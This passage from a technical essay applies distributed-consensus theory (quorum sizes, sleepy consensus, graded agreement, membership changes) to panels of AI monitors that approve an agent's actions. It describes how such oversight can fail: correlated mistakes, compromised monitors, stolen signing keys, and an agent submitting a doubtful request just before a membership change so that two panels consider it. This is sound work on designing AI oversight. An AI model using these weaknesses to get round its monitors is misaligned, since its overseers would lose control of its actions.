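Faulty members may also stay silent, so the panel can rely on only N − f votes, and the quorum q can be at most N − f. Together the two conditions give N + f < 2q ≤ 2N − 2f, which is possible only if N > 3f. The smallest panel that tolerates f faulty members therefore has 3f + 1 members and a quorum of 2f + 1. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a file service built on this rule that was only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one.

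A panel of seven can tolerate two faulty members with a quorum of five. Suppose members 1 to 5 vote to approve a request and members 3 to 7 vote to refuse it. Members 3, 4 and 5 are in both groups, and at most two of them are faulty. At least one non-faulty member would have had to vote both ways, which can't happen, so the panel can't reach both verdicts. A quorum of four would not be enough, because a single faulty member could vote both ways. If member 4 did so, members 1 to 4 could approve the request while members 4 to 7 refused it.

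If three of the seven members are absent, only four can vote, so the panel reaches no verdict even if all four are honest and agree. Lowering the quorum to four for the evening would be unsafe. If five members approved the request in the afternoon and four refuse it in the evening, the two groups may share only two members, and both of those members could be faulty. Quorums that adapt to attendance need further assumptions to avoid such conflicting verdicts.

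The operator can instead plan for absences when setting the panel's size. If a honest members may be absent in addition to f faulty ones, the panel can rely on only N − f − a votes, and the same derivation gives

N ≥ 3f + 2a + 1.

Each faulty member the panel must tolerate therefore adds three seats to its required size, and each absence adds two. A panel needs 13 members and a quorum of eight to tolerate two faulty members and three absences. If the operator assumes that nobody is faulty, seven members and a quorum of four are enough to tolerate three absences.

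The classical rule was designed for computers that all produce the same answer when they work properly, but members of an oversight panel can disagree even when none of them is faulty. If seven members split four to three, neither verdict has the five votes it needs. The panel then needs a default, such as leaving the files alone until a person reviews the case. This default is not a verdict, so approving the request later would not violate finality.

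A gate that missed the vote can get the result from fewer members than a quorum. In Castro and Liskov's system, a client accepts a result once f + 1 members report it, because at least one of them is not faulty. On the panel of seven, three matching reports are enough. Each report must give the panel's settled verdict, not the member's own vote.

Smaller panels are sometimes enough. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, explains that N > 2f suffices if a single gate sends the same copy of the action to every monitor and the question is factual, such as whether a payment matches the order. All non-faulty monitors eventually answer such a question correctly, so any f + 1 matching answers must be right. A panel of five can then tolerate two faulty members. Non-faulty monitors may disagree on questions of judgement, such as whether the instruction "free some space"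 covers backups. For those questions, the gates have to agree on one outcome, and N > 3f applies again.

All these numbers depend on f being a realistic limit. Castro and Liskov assume that computers fail independently, and suggest giving each one different software, a different administrator and a different root password. If five monitors run on the same model, whatever compromises one might compromise all five.

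### The Honest Quorum Problem

Overlapping quorums prevent contradictory verdicts but not wrong ones. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes cases in which members who all follow the procedure form a quorum for a bad action. In one example, an operator asks to give a deployment account write access to a production system. Every monitor sees the same evidence, answers on time and signs a single vote. The quorum approves, and the change breaks the separation between systems that the monitors were supposed to protect. The preprint sets out a theory and doesn't test it on real panels.

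He and Yu prove that no rule can rule out such approvals by looking only at the votes. If members cast the same votes on a good request and a bad one, the rule has to treat both alike, and nothing in the protocol prevents members from doing so. A guarantee needs something more, such as a trusted check of the action, or a limit on how many members make the same mistake. The preprint develops the second option with two limits:

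- e is the largest number of members expected to wrongly approve the same bad request.
- u is the largest number of members expected to give no usable approval to a good request. It includes wrong refusals, abstentions, timeouts and answers that the software can't match with the others.

Faulty members are not part of either number, because f covers them. Each limit holds only with a stated probability, such as 95%. A quorum of q approvals then has to satisfy three conditions:

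- q > f + e, so that the faulty and mistaken members together can't approve a bad request.
- 2q − N > f, so that contradictory verdicts can't both pass.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good request can still collect enough approvals.

The second condition is the classical one and doesn't contain e, because mistaken members still vote only once. If e and u are both zero, the three conditions reduce to the rule of 3f + 1 members.

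For a panel of ten with f = 1 and u = 2, the result depends on e as follows.

| Condition | e = 3 | e = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests can't pass | q > 4 | q > 7 |
| No contradictory verdicts | q > 5.5 | q > 5.5 |
| Good requests can pass | q ≤ 7 | q ≤ 7 |
| Quorums that work | 6 or 7 | None |

With e = 3, the choice between six and seven depends on which estimate the operator trusts less. A quorum of six still works if three honest votes are unusable instead of two. A quorum of seven still works if five members wrongly approve a bad request, while six allows for only four.

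With e = 6, any quorum either lets some bad requests through or blocks some good ones. Adding an eleventh member solves this only if that member adds nothing to e or u, in which case a quorum of eight satisfies all three conditions. If the new member is a copy of a model that already makes the shared mistake, e rises to seven and again no quorum works. More generally, He and Yu also prove that if copies of one model can form a quorum by themselves, the probability of approving a bad request is at least the probability that they all make the same mistake, however many more copies the operator adds.

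A cautious operator might prefer to treat every mistaken member as faulty. With f = 1 and e = 3, the classical rule would then require 13 members. When u = 2, the three conditions require only eight members and a quorum of five, because they don't allow for a mistaken member voting both ways.

### Estimating the limits

To estimate e, the operator gives the whole panel a set of requests known to be bad and counts how many members wrongly approve each one. The operator estimates u in the same way, using good requests. The good and bad labels should come from something more reliable than the panel, such as an executable test or an audited expert decision.

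The operator has to count joint mistakes directly, because members' individual error rates and the correlations between pairs don't determine how often the whole panel will be wrong. Suppose three monitors each wrongly approve half of a set of bad requests, any two of them both approve a quarter, and approval has to be unanimous. In one panel that fits these rates, either two monitors or none approve each request, so the panel lets none through. In another, either one or all three approve each request, and the panel lets through 25%.

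Rare joint mistakes take many test cases to measure. If no more than three members wrongly approve any of 59 randomly chosen bad requests, the operator can be 95% confident that e = 3 holds for at least 95% of such requests. Showing that it holds for 99.9% would take 2,995 requests without an exception, and showing that there is no more than one exception in a million would take about three million. If the operator has fewer cases or finds some exceptions, He and Yu recommend setting the quorum from the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate.

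Formatting problems alone can use up much of u. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of the AI judges' outputs were unusable before repairs. If nine honest members each failed that often and independently, more than two votes would be unusable in 4.9% of cases, so u = 2 would barely hold with 95% probability, leaving no room for wrong refusals. In an example from He and Yu, two models write the same access permission with its fields in a different order. Software that compares the raw text would treat these as different requests and split the votes, so it should convert both to a standard form first.

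The estimates apply only to the kinds of cases tested. An attacker can look for unusual requests on which many members make the same mistake, so a limit measured on routine requests may not hold. He and Yu recommend testing with deliberately misleading cases and with whole categories of request that the operator kept out of the original sample.

The estimates also become outdated when the membership changes. He and Yu suggest the estimates should expire after about 30 days, or immediately if any model version, document collection or tool changes. Until the operator repeats the tests, the panel would use a stricter quorum or send cases to people.

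In the worst case, an untested replacement who isn't faulty adds one to both e and u. For the panel of ten, one such replacement gives e = 4 and u = 3. A quorum of six still satisfies all three conditions, but a quorum of seven might block good requests. After two untested replacements, e = 5 and u = 4, and no quorum is certain to work. An operator who expects replacements therefore has a reason to choose six over seven, and to replace one member at a time.

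For some panels, no quorum can make up for shared mistakes. For example, Zhou and Lin's three small models all accepted the same 15.9% of the false statements that contained a wrong number. Unless the operator tolerates failures at that rate, e is three on a panel of three, and even a unanimous vote can't satisfy q > f + e. The operator then has to lower e, for instance by giving the members trusted references.

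### Counting sources instead of votes

A quorum can also depend on what the approving members have read. In Zanolini's tests with twelve small AI monitors, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at equal safety. Payments suit this approach because a company can check their details against independent records. Such records may not exist for questions of judgement.

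The backup panel could require approvals based on at least two sources, such as the retention policy and the restore-test log. In the original vote, A and B both approved the deletion because the files were past their retention period. If the human relied on the same policy, the three approvals would count as one source, and the files would stay until someone checked the restore-test log.

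## Reaching one verdict among whichever members are present

A panel of seven with a quorum of five can't pass anything when three members are absent, even if the other four agree. Computer scientists have found conditions under which the members who are present can safely decide on their own. They worked these out for blockchains, which are shared records maintained by many computers, any of which may switch off at any time. The theory wasn't developed for oversight panels, so using it for one extends it to a new setting.

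### Outvoting the faulty members who are present

In *The Sleepy Model of Consensus*, Pass and Shi (2016) assume a fixed list of members that everyone knows. At any moment, each member is awake or asleep. A sleeping member, like an absent member of an oversight panel, sends nothing and receives its messages when it wakes. Members fall asleep without warning, and nobody knows how many others are awake. In this literature, a member is *honest* if it follows the procedure, even if its judgment is mistaken.

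Pass and Shi point out that older protocols fail in this setting even if 99% of the awake members are honest. Some reject late messages, which include everything a member missed while asleep. Others wait for a fixed number of votes that may never come. Pass and Shi's protocol needs only an honest majority among the awake members, although their proof also restricts how faulty members' attendance may change.

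Suppose one of the seven members is faulty and three others are asleep. With a fixed quorum of five, the panel stalls because only four members are awake. A protocol for the sleepy model can still reach a verdict, because the three honest members awake outnumber the faulty one. It could do so even with four members asleep, when two honest members would outnumber the faulty one. With a fixed quorum, a panel would need ten members to tolerate one faulty member and three absences.

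If attendance can change freely, no protocol can work unless a majority of the awake members are honest. Suppose a human reviewer returns on Monday and receives two records of the weekend's verdicts, one from the honest members and one that the faulty members invented. If there are at least as many faulty members as honest ones, they can make their record look just as credible, and the reviewer can't tell which is real.

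Relying on whichever members are present creates a risk that a fixed quorum avoids. Suppose two of the seven members are faulty and an attacker makes three of the five honest ones time out, leaving two honest members and two faulty ones. A panel with a quorum of five would issue no verdict, but a panel that relies on whoever is present would lose its guarantee of consistency and might issue contradictory verdicts.

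### When a delayed message looks like an absence

Protocols for the sleepy model also assume that every message arrives within a known time limit. Suppose four of the seven members run in one data centre and three in another, and the link between the two fails. Each group has to continue without the other, because the members it can't hear from might be asleep. If one group approves a request and the other refuses it, the panel has issued opposite verdicts even though no member is faulty.

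The smaller group could stop whenever it hears from fewer than four members, but then it would also stop when the others really were asleep. A better voting rule can't help, because the members receive the same messages in both situations.

*SoK* (Saraswat and Nag, 2025), a survey of research on faster final decisions in blockchains, describes a theorem by Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden that no protocol can be *adaptive* and also have *finality*. An adaptive protocol keeps producing decisions without knowing how much participation to expect. A protocol has finality if its decisions never conflict, apart from a tiny probability of error, even when the network delays messages for an unknown length of time. The theorem assumes that such delays can happen and that members can't tell when one has begun or ended. It doesn't apply if every message arrives within a known time limit.

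A panel that can't rely on a time limit needs some other knowledge. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) compare several assumptions in *Consensus in the Known Participation Model with Byzantine Failures and Sleepy Replicas*. For a panel of seven with one faulty member, their formulas give the following limits.

| Known limit on message delays? | What else the panel relies on | Honest members that may sleep at once |
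|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing | 4 |
| No | Nothing | No protocol works |
| No | A known minimum number of honest members awake | 1 |
| No | The same, and all honest members eventually wake and stay awake | 3 |
| No | Members save their votes, and all honest members eventually wake and stay awake | 6 |

Under the assumptions in the last two rows, the panel may have to wait for a verdict until everyone is awake.

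A member that doesn't save its votes may contradict itself after a crash. Suppose monitor B approves a request, crashes, restarts without any record of its vote, and refuses the same request. B is honest, but it has voted both ways, as a faulty member might. Wang and colleagues prove that a panel with only 3f + 1 members, where f is the number of faulty ones, can't tolerate sleeping members if messages may be delayed and no member saves anything. In a demonstration, an attacker exploited this memory loss to spend the same money twice on a system running HotStuff, a well-known agreement protocol. Saving two items on each computer prevented the attack. A language model starts each call with no memory of earlier ones unless software supplies it, so the software around each monitor should save the monitor's vote before sending it.

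### Graded agreement, step by step

Even when messages arrive on time, members can't simply adopt the majority of the votes they receive, because they may receive different votes. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 are honest, member 4 is faulty, and members 5, 6 and 7 are asleep. Members 1 and 2 approve a request and member 3 refuses it. Member 4 sends a refusal to member 3 only. Members 1 and 2 each count two approvals among three votes, which is a majority, but member 3 counts two among four, which is not.

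*Graded agreement* deals with this by attaching a grade to each member's result. The grade indicates how sure the member can be that the others have found the same majority. D'Amato, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *TOB-SVD*, use a version with grades 0, 1 and 2. If messages take at most ten seconds, it works as follows for a vote on one request:

1. At the start, every awake member signs its vote and sends it to the whole panel. From then on, members forward every vote they receive. If somebody has sent two different votes, they forward both as proof.
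2. After 10 seconds and again after 20 seconds, each member saves a copy of the votes it has received, leaving out anyone who has voted both ways.
3. After 30 seconds, a member gives a verdict grade 0 if its supporters are more than half of everyone the member has heard from.
4. After 40 seconds, the member gives the verdict grade 1 if the supporters in its 20-second copy are more than half of everyone it has heard from by now.
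5. After 50 seconds, it gives the verdict grade 2 if the supporters in its 10-second copy pass the same test.

Before each count, members remove supporters who have since turned out to have voted both ways, but still include them among those they have heard from. In symbols, verdict v gets grade 2 if

|Vᵥ(10) ∩ Vᵥ(50)| > |S(50)| / 2.

Here Vᵥ(t) is the set of members known by time t to have voted only for v, and S(t) is the set of all members heard from by then. Grade 1 uses 20 and 40 seconds in place of 10 and 50, and grade 0 uses 30 seconds for both. A member that was asleep when it should have saved a copy skips the grade that needs that copy.

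The method works because a higher grade requires a member to count supporters earlier and total attendance later. Suppose member 1 gives approval grade 2. It had received all the supporting votes by 10 seconds and forwarded them, so member 3 had them by 20 seconds. By 50 seconds, member 1 had also heard from everyone member 3 knew about at 40 seconds, and had received any proof member 3 then held that someone had voted both ways. So when member 3 tests for grade 1, it counts at least as many supporters as member 1 did, out of a total that is no larger, and approval must pass. The same argument shows that if one member gives a verdict grade 1, the others give it at least grade 0. D'Amato and colleagues credit this technique, called a time-shifted quorum, to Momose and Ren.

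Member 4 can still cause differences by choosing when to send its refusal. In the table, the refusal reaches member 3 just before the time shown, and member 3's forwarded copy takes the full ten seconds to reach members 1 and 2.

| Refusal reaches member 3 | Members 1 and 2 give approval | Member 3 gives approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 30 seconds | Grade 0 | No grade |
| Before 40 seconds | Grade 1 | Grade 0 |
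| Before 50 seconds | Grade 2 | Grade 1 |

In each case, the honest members end up only one step apart.

### What each grade permits

D'Amato and colleagues designed TOB-SVD to build a growing list of blockchain transactions. For an oversight panel, the list would contain its verdicts. In each cycle, members propose the next entry and draw lots to decide whose proposal takes priority. Each grade from the previous cycle then permits a different step:

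- Grade 0 makes a list a *candidate*, so a member may propose an entry that extends it.
- Grade 1 makes it a *lock*. The member may vote only for that list or for one that extends it.
- Grade 2 makes it a *decision*, so a gate may carry out the verdict.

If any honest member decides on a list, every other honest member taking part has at least a lock on that list. In the next cycle and every later one, the honest members all vote for that list or an extension of it. Because they outnumber the faulty members, a conflicting list can't win a majority.

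In the lottery, each member uses its secret key to calculate a number that others can check but could not have predicted, and the highest number wins. An honest member wins more than half the time, and when it does, its proposal becomes a decision. A decision takes at least six times the limit on message delay, and ten times on average for an entry that arrives just before a new proposal. With a ten-second limit, these times are 60 and 100 seconds. Raising the limit to five minutes makes opposite verdicts less likely but increases the times to 30 and 50 minutes. Software can send, forward and count the votes, so the monitors don't have to judge the case again at each step.

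A panel can sometimes reach a verdict faster if its honest members agree from the start. Efron, Neu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus* that a single exchange of messages is enough in this case only if at least about 70.7% of the awake members are honest. When attendance is fixed and known, about two thirds is enough. If attendance can change, a panel with three honest members and one faulty one awake (75% honest) can finish in one exchange, but a panel with two honest members and one faulty one (67%) needs two.

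Choosing the winning proposal by lottery works poorly when an oversight panel is divided. Blockchain members accept any valid transaction, so it hardly matters whose proposal wins. A monitor has its own view of whether a deletion is safe, but the protocol requires it to support the winning proposal unless a lock prevents this. If members 1 and 2 approve, member 3 refuses, and member 4 prevents a majority, the verdict could depend on who wins the lottery.

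An operator could instead use the protocol to agree on a list of the members' signed votes, then apply the panel's own voting rule to that list. Every gate would reach the same verdict from the same votes, whether the rule required three approvals or used log-odds weights. However, a faulty lottery winner might propose a list with some votes missing, so members would need a rule for rejecting incomplete lists, which TOB-SVD doesn't supply.

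### What the members are guaranteed

*Fully Fluctuating Sleepy Consensus from Minimal Assumptions* (Nieto, Efron and colleagues, 2026) guarantees safety (no contradictory verdicts) and liveness (every honest member that stays awake long enough eventually reaches a verdict). It also guarantees *validity*, which means that if all honest members awake at the start hold the same view, no honest member outputs a different verdict.

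Validity says nothing about a panel whose honest members disagree. If two approve and one refuses, either verdict satisfies the definition.

The guarantees do not ensure that the verdict is right. Suppose C and D time out on the backup request and the human has gone home, leaving only A and B awake. Both approve because the files are past the retention period. Validity then requires the protocol to approve, even though nobody has tested the newer backups. If B also falls asleep, A decides alone, because the guarantees require only that a majority of the awake members be honest.

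A panel therefore still needs a minimum number of approvals to guard against mistaken members. If it requires three, A and B can't pass the request on their own. The minimum brings back some of the stalling that the sleepy model was meant to avoid, but three approvals are easier to collect than the five that a seven-member panel needs for a fixed quorum. The operator can set a higher minimum for more dangerous actions, as long as all gates apply the same number to the same request.

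### Faulty members that sleep and return

TOB-SVD lets honest members come and go, but it assumes that faulty members are always present. With ten-second delays, an honest member counts towards the required majority only after it has been present for 20 seconds. A faulty member counts against that majority from 50 seconds before it becomes faulty, and does so permanently. This is strict, because a member that misbehaved once in March still counts against the panel in November.

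Honest members can be outvoted even when they are the majority of those awake. Suppose four honest and three faulty members are awake during the day, but only two honest members and one faulty one remain in the evening. The two faulty members who leave can give their secret signing keys to the one who stays, which can then cast three votes against two.

Bitcoin avoids this problem by making participation depend on continuous computing work, which nobody can do on behalf of a computer that is switched off. Signatures take almost no computation, so one computer can imitate many. Malkhi, Momose and Ren (2023) call this costless simulation, and explain that it is why Pass and Shi's original model keeps the attendance of faulty members stable. Most work on that model requires the honest members awake at any time to outnumber the faulty members awake at any other time. The evening's two honest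 members do not meet this requirement because three faulty members were awake during the day.

Efron, Neu and Pitassi (2025) instead assume a weaker attacker in *Fully-Fluctuating Participation in Sleepy Consensus*. Their *external adversary* can make a faulty member sign anything while that member is awake, but can't obtain the member's key. This assumption is plausible on many blockchains because a member who hands over its key risks losing the money it has deposited. An AI monitor has no such deposit, but a panel's operator could get a similar effect by keeping the keys in separate hardware that signs only for a monitor that is currently running. This protects the panel only if an attacker who controls a monitor can't copy keys from that hardware or keep using it after the monitor goes offline.

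Even without the key, a faulty member can misuse its signature in two ways. Before it leaves, it can sign votes for later rounds and give them to an accomplice. When it arrives, it can sign votes for earlier rounds and pretend to have been there all along. Efron, Neu and Pitassi call these forward and backward simulation.

Members could prevent anyone from signing votes in advance by requiring each vote to include an unpredictable number that changes every round. But it is hard to get everyone to accept the same number without first solving the agreement problem. Efron, Neu and Pitassi use a *verifiable delay function*, a calculation that takes a certain time to finish but whose result others can check quickly. Their method lets attendance fluctuate freely as long as honest members outnumber faulty ones over short periods. It also requires that an attacker with special hardware can't do the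 calculation much faster than everyone else.

### Checking who is awake

Nieto and colleagues remove that requirement by having members test each other. Suppose member 1 sends member 7 a new random number and gets it back signed. Member 7 couldn't have signed it in advance, so the signature proves to member 1 that 7 is awake. Member 2 can't rely on this proof, because members 1 and 7 might both be faulty and have agreed on the number beforehand. But if member 1 also passes on a new random number chosen by member 2, and 7 signs that too, member 2 has its own proof that 7 is awake.

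The full method, *graded wakeness*, extends this to the whole panel. A round here is the time messages need to arrive:

1. In round 0, each awake member sends everyone a new random number. Members forward all the numbers they receive during the next two rounds.
2. In round 3, each member signs every number it has received and sends out the signatures.
3. In round 4, each member makes a strict list of those who signed every number it had received by round 2.
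4. In round 5, it makes a medium list of those who signed every number it had received by round 1.
5. In round 6, it makes a loose list of those who signed the number it chose itself.

Everyone on member 1's strict list is also on member 2's medium list. Any number that member 2 had by round 1 reached member 1 by round 2, so whoever signed all of member 1's numbers also signed all of member 2's. For the same reason, everyone on member 2's medium list is on member 1's loose list.

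Members then vote by graded agreement and use these lists to decide whose votes count. For the highest grade of a two-grade vote, a member counts supporters from its strict list and total attendance from its loose list, so the lists work like the early and late counts in TOB-SVD. If an honest member finds a majority for a verdict this way, the others will find a majority for the same verdict on their medium lists. Votes that a sleeping member signed yesterday don't count, because that member can't sign today's random numbers.

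The complete protocol needs honest members to stay awake for a while. At any given moment, the honest members who are awake throughout the 13 rounds before it and the 13 rounds after it must outnumber all the members who are both faulty and awake at any time in the later 13 rounds. With ten-second rounds, each of these periods lasts a little over two minutes. If faulty members take turns, each appearing for a few seconds, all who appear within the later period count. Apart from this requirement, attendance can change without limit, and there may be more faulty members awake tomorrow than honest members awake today.

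The protocol can also readmit a member after a repair. Suppose the operator finds malware on member 4 and resets it. The malware may already have signed refusals for later votes. If the repaired member approves a request in one of those votes, it appears to have voted both ways, and the others discard its approval. If this happens to many repaired members at once, a verdict can lose its majority after some honest members have output it. The other honest members may then release their locks and settle on the opposite verdict.

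Nieto and colleagues prevent this by making each member sign its current vote together with the random numbers. An old refusal doesn't include the new numbers, so the others ignore it. The attacker must also not have the signing key after the repair. If the malware might have copied the key, the operator has to replace it, which changes the membership list.

Repairs cause a separate problem for the lottery, because an attacker that has controlled every member at some point could have calculated all their future lottery numbers and might use them to keep honest members from winning. Nieto and colleagues therefore assume that, in enough cycles, at least one honest member that has stayed awake has a lottery number that nobody has calculated in advance. If this assumption fails, the panel may never reach a verdict, but it still won't issue two contradictory ones.

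The preprint shows that such a protocol is possible and leaves speed for later work. Without repairs, its proof guarantees an honest lottery winner with probability at least one in seven per cycle on a seven-member panel. In the worst case, the panel would wait an average of seven cycles for an honest winner and then need one more to finish. With 13 ten-second rounds per cycle, the whole process would take about 17 minutes.

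### Provisional and final verdicts

The operator still has to choose what the panel does when the network fails. A panel that decides with whichever members are present stays available but may issue opposite verdicts. Waiting for a full quorum makes its verdicts final, but the agent may have to stop for the night.

*Ebb-and-Flow Protocols* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2020) combines the two approaches. Members keep a provisional list of decisions, which whoever is awake can extend, and a final list, which grows only when a full quorum confirms its entries. The provisional list is reliable as long as messages arrive on time. The final list never contains conflicting decisions, however long the delays, but it may stop growing until the network recovers and all honest members are awake. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, uses this design. Saraswat and Nag report that Ethereum takes about 15 minutes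 to make an entry final, and that attackers can exploit the wait by rearranging recent entries.

On the seven-member panel, the four members awake in the evening could issue a provisional approval, which would become final once five members had confirmed it. If the link between the data centres fails, the groups of four and three may issue opposite provisional verdicts, but neither group can make its verdict final. When the link returns, the panel keeps one verdict and drops the other, which doesn't violate finality because neither was final.

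An agent can act on a provisional approval if the operator can fully undo the action later. Instead of deleting the forty backup files, the agent could move them to another storage system. This frees the disk at once, and the agent can delete the files after final approval or move them back after a refusal. Pausing a program or temporarily blocking an account would usually qualify too, although an interruption causes problems of its own. Deleting the last copy of a file, sending a payment or publishing data should wait for final approval. Permission to read confidential data should also wait, because nobody can make the agent's operator or an outside recipient forget what they have seen.

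An action may also become harder to undo as the agent keeps working. If the agent fills the freed disk with new data, the backup files no longer fit back on it. The gate should therefore treat later requests as provisional if they depend on a provisional approval, and keep enough space free to move the files back.

The operator also has to decide whether members who confirm a provisional verdict should judge the case themselves. On a blockchain, participants confirm that an entry belongs in the shared list without reconsidering whether the payment was wise. If an oversight panel does the same, the morning members only make the evening's judgement permanent, including any mistake in it. If they judge the case themselves, the final verdict may differ from the provisional one. That takes more work, but it lets a member that was absent in the evening ask for a restore test before the agent deletes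 the files.

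## Handing over from one membership to the next

An absent member is still on the panel's list, so everyone knows how many votes make a majority. Replacing a member changes the list, and for a while different parts of the system may be using different lists.

### Two majorities with nobody in common

Suppose the operator replaces monitor A on the backup panel with a new monitor, F. The old list is A to E, where E is the human reviewer, and the new list is B to F. Each list needs three votes for a verdict. The request to delete the forty backup files arrives during the change. A, B and E approve it, C and D refuse it as before, and F also refuses.

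One data centre's gate still has the old list. It counts approvals from A, B and E and deletes the files. The other data centre's gate has the new list, counts refusals from C, D and F, and records a refusal. No member is faulty or has voted twice. Any two majorities of the same five-member list share a member, but these two lists have six names between them, which is enough for two majorities of three with no member in common.

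Sending the new list to both gates at once shortens the risky period but doesn't remove it, because messages arrive at different times and a gate may be offline. Even a panel with a single gate can contradict itself if the gate crashes after approving and its standby starts up with the new list.

Databases that keep copies of their data on several servers have the same problem whenever they replace a server. According to *It's not a lie if you don't get caught* (2026), most protocols for reaching agreement among computers don't explicitly discuss changes of membership. *LeaseGuard* (2025) describes two methods for changing membership in Raft, a popular protocol for keeping the copies identical.

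### Requiring a majority of both lists

The first method is *joint consensus*. During the change, a verdict needs a majority of the old list and a majority of the new one. In the example, three of the old five approve and three of the new five refuse. Neither verdict has both majorities, so the files stay until somebody resolves the case.

An oversight panel could apply joint consensus in three steps:

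1. The operator announces that both lists now count. Members who accept this stop voting under the old list alone, but their earlier votes on open cases stand.
2. Once majorities of both lists have accepted, the old list can't decide a new case by itself, because at most two of its five members would still vote that way. Cases that were already open need majorities of both lists.
3. The operator announces the new list. Once a majority of its members have accepted it, it can decide new cases alone. Monitor A leaves when the last of the older cases is settled.

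The old and new lists can differ by any number of members. Requiring a majority of both lists often takes no extra votes. For example, any three approvals from B, C, D and E are a majority of both.

However, the old members have to remain available during the change. *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid* (2018), which describes a system for tracking the members of large computer clusters, notes that a change can stall unless majorities of both the old and new membership lists keep working until the new list takes over. If an operator knows that a supplier will shut down a model in December, they should start the handover while the model is still running.

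### Adding the new member first

The second method changes one member at a time. The operator first adds F, making a list of six with a majority of four. If A, B and E have approved a request under the old list, only C, D and F are left to refuse it, one short of a majority. The operator then removes A, leaving five members with a majority of three. Any four of the six also share a member with any three of the remaining five.

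A majority of the original list and a majority of the final list can still have no members in common. The operator can therefore remove A only after four of the six members have accepted the longer list and the panel has settled the cases that were open when F joined.

Even with this precaution, two changes can conflict. Diego Ongaro, one of Raft's designers, announced a bug of this kind in the original version of the method. *Notes on Raft's Reconfiguration Bug* (2024) explains that each new list overlaps with the list it came from, but two lists made from the same earlier list may not overlap with each other.

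This bug could affect the backup panel halfway through its swap, when it has six members. Suppose one operator starts to remove A but loses her connection, and a colleague who can't see the unfinished change removes B. The two resulting lists have five members each. B, C and D can then approve a request under the first list while A, E and F refuse it under the second. Under Ongaro's fix, a new coordinator must get some other entry accepted under the current list before changing the membership. After that, an unfinished change left by an earlier coordinator can no longer succeed.

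Cockroach Labs had a different problem. Its database, CockroachDB, was vulnerable to outages between the two changes, and at first the company just made the changes as quickly as possible. But a CockroachDB cluster has many thousands of sections, and at any time one of them might be changing its membership. The company switched to joint consensus in release 19.2.

An AI panel would be similarly vulnerable if F were a newer model from A's supplier, because an outage at the supplier would take both offline. With the six-member list, the other four members would then all have to agree. With joint consensus, any three of them would be enough, since three is a majority of both lists.

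### How much overlap faulty members require

If up to f members may be faulty, the groups that reach two verdicts must share at least f + 1 members, even when the membership list changes between the verdicts. The table shows the smallest possible overlap between a group that decides before the change and one that decides at the next stage.

| Method | Five members, none faulty | Seven members, two faulty |
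|---|---|---|
| Direct swap | 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 | 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 |
| Add first, then remove | 3 + 4 − 6 = 1 | 5 + 6 − 8 = 3 |
| Joint consensus | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 |
| Overlap needed | 1 | 3 |

A direct swap on the seven-member panel leaves two shared members, and both may be faulty. The two repairs still work with faulty members if the panel uses the larger quorums of five out of seven and six out of eight.

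In *Seamless Reconfiguration for DAG BFT (Technical Report)*, Hu, Jehl and colleagues (2026) combine elements of both repairs in a protocol that tolerates faulty members. Each change adds or removes at most one member. Members work in numbered rounds and label each batch of messages with the membership list it belongs to. When a member starts the change, it keeps both the old and new lists in use for four more rounds, so members don't have to switch at the same moment and the system never pauses. Hu and colleagues prove that the protocol works however long messages take, provided they eventually arrive.

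Their proof also assumes that no more than f members of any list are ever faulty, even after that list has been replaced. Suppose two of the seven members are faulty and honest monitor A retires. If somebody steals A's signing key a year later, the old list has three faulty members, and a gate that hasn't received notice of the change might accept a false verdict from it. *Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures* (2020) describes a method that assumes nothing about a list after it has been replaced. If the panel's protocol doesn't offer that protection, the operator should at least destroy a departing member's key.

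### Epochs and open cases

A panel can change even when its membership doesn't, so an epoch has to freeze the members' exact model versions and prompts, the rubric, the weights, the thresholds and the quorum, as well as the list of members. Its version number should cover all of these.

Every vote carries its epoch's number, and a gate counts votes together only if their numbers match. Without this rule, the gate might combine B's approval, given under a rubric that ignored restore tests, with F's, given under a rubric that required them, and the verdict would follow neither rubric. *Transaction-Driven Dynamic Reconfiguration for Certificate-Based Payment Systems* (2026) has a similar rule for payment networks. Once a working validator, a computer that approves payments, has installed a new list, it rejects approvals signed under the old one.

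Version numbers alone don't prevent contradictory verdicts. A, B and E could approve the deletion in epoch 7 while C, D and F refuse it in epoch 8, and each verdict would have three correctly numbered votes. The panel therefore has to close epoch 7 before voting starts in epoch 8. It can do this by having three of the five epoch 7 members declare that they will cast no more votes in that epoch and hand over the votes they have cast. If an approval has already passed, at least one of those three members voted for it.

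The new panel may still not know the result. If C, D and E close the epoch, they report two refusals and one approval. A and B might have given the other two approvals, so the new panel has to ask them or check the gates' records before it can refuse the request.

A panel can choose its new members by verdict. *PRDTs* (2025), a paper on building agreement protocols from reusable parts, describes a design in which each round decides both its own result and the membership for the next decision. The next round can't begin until both are settled. If an oversight panel worked this way, an administrator couldn't change its members without the panel's agreement, much as AWS requires an approval team to accept any changes to the team.

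This protection doesn't work when a supplier updates a model under the same name, because the epoch number stays the same even though a member has changed. If the supplier reports a version with each answer, the software around the monitor can compare it with the version in the epoch's record and stop counting that monitor's votes if the two differ.

The operator must also decide what happens to cases that are still open when an epoch ends. One option is to finish them under the old version, which holds each case to one standard and suits a routine replacement. In *BMS* (2021), which describes membership changes for blockchains, a change waits until the system has processed all the requests ahead of it. But the old members must stay until their last case is finished, which could take days if somebody has to run a restore test.

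The other option is to discard the votes and start again under the new version. This makes more sense if the operator is replacing a compromised member, whose votes are suspect. It may also be the only option if too few of the old members still answer.

However, restarting gives an agent that knows about a coming change a way to have two panels consider a doubtful request, by submitting it just before the change. The operator can limit this by restarting only undecided cases, so a request that three of the five members have already refused stays refused.

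Fixed epochs also delay urgent changes. If an attacker takes over monitor D on the second day of a 30-day epoch, the panel shouldn't have to wait four weeks to remove it. The operator can then end the epoch early, as long as the panel closes it in the usual way.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

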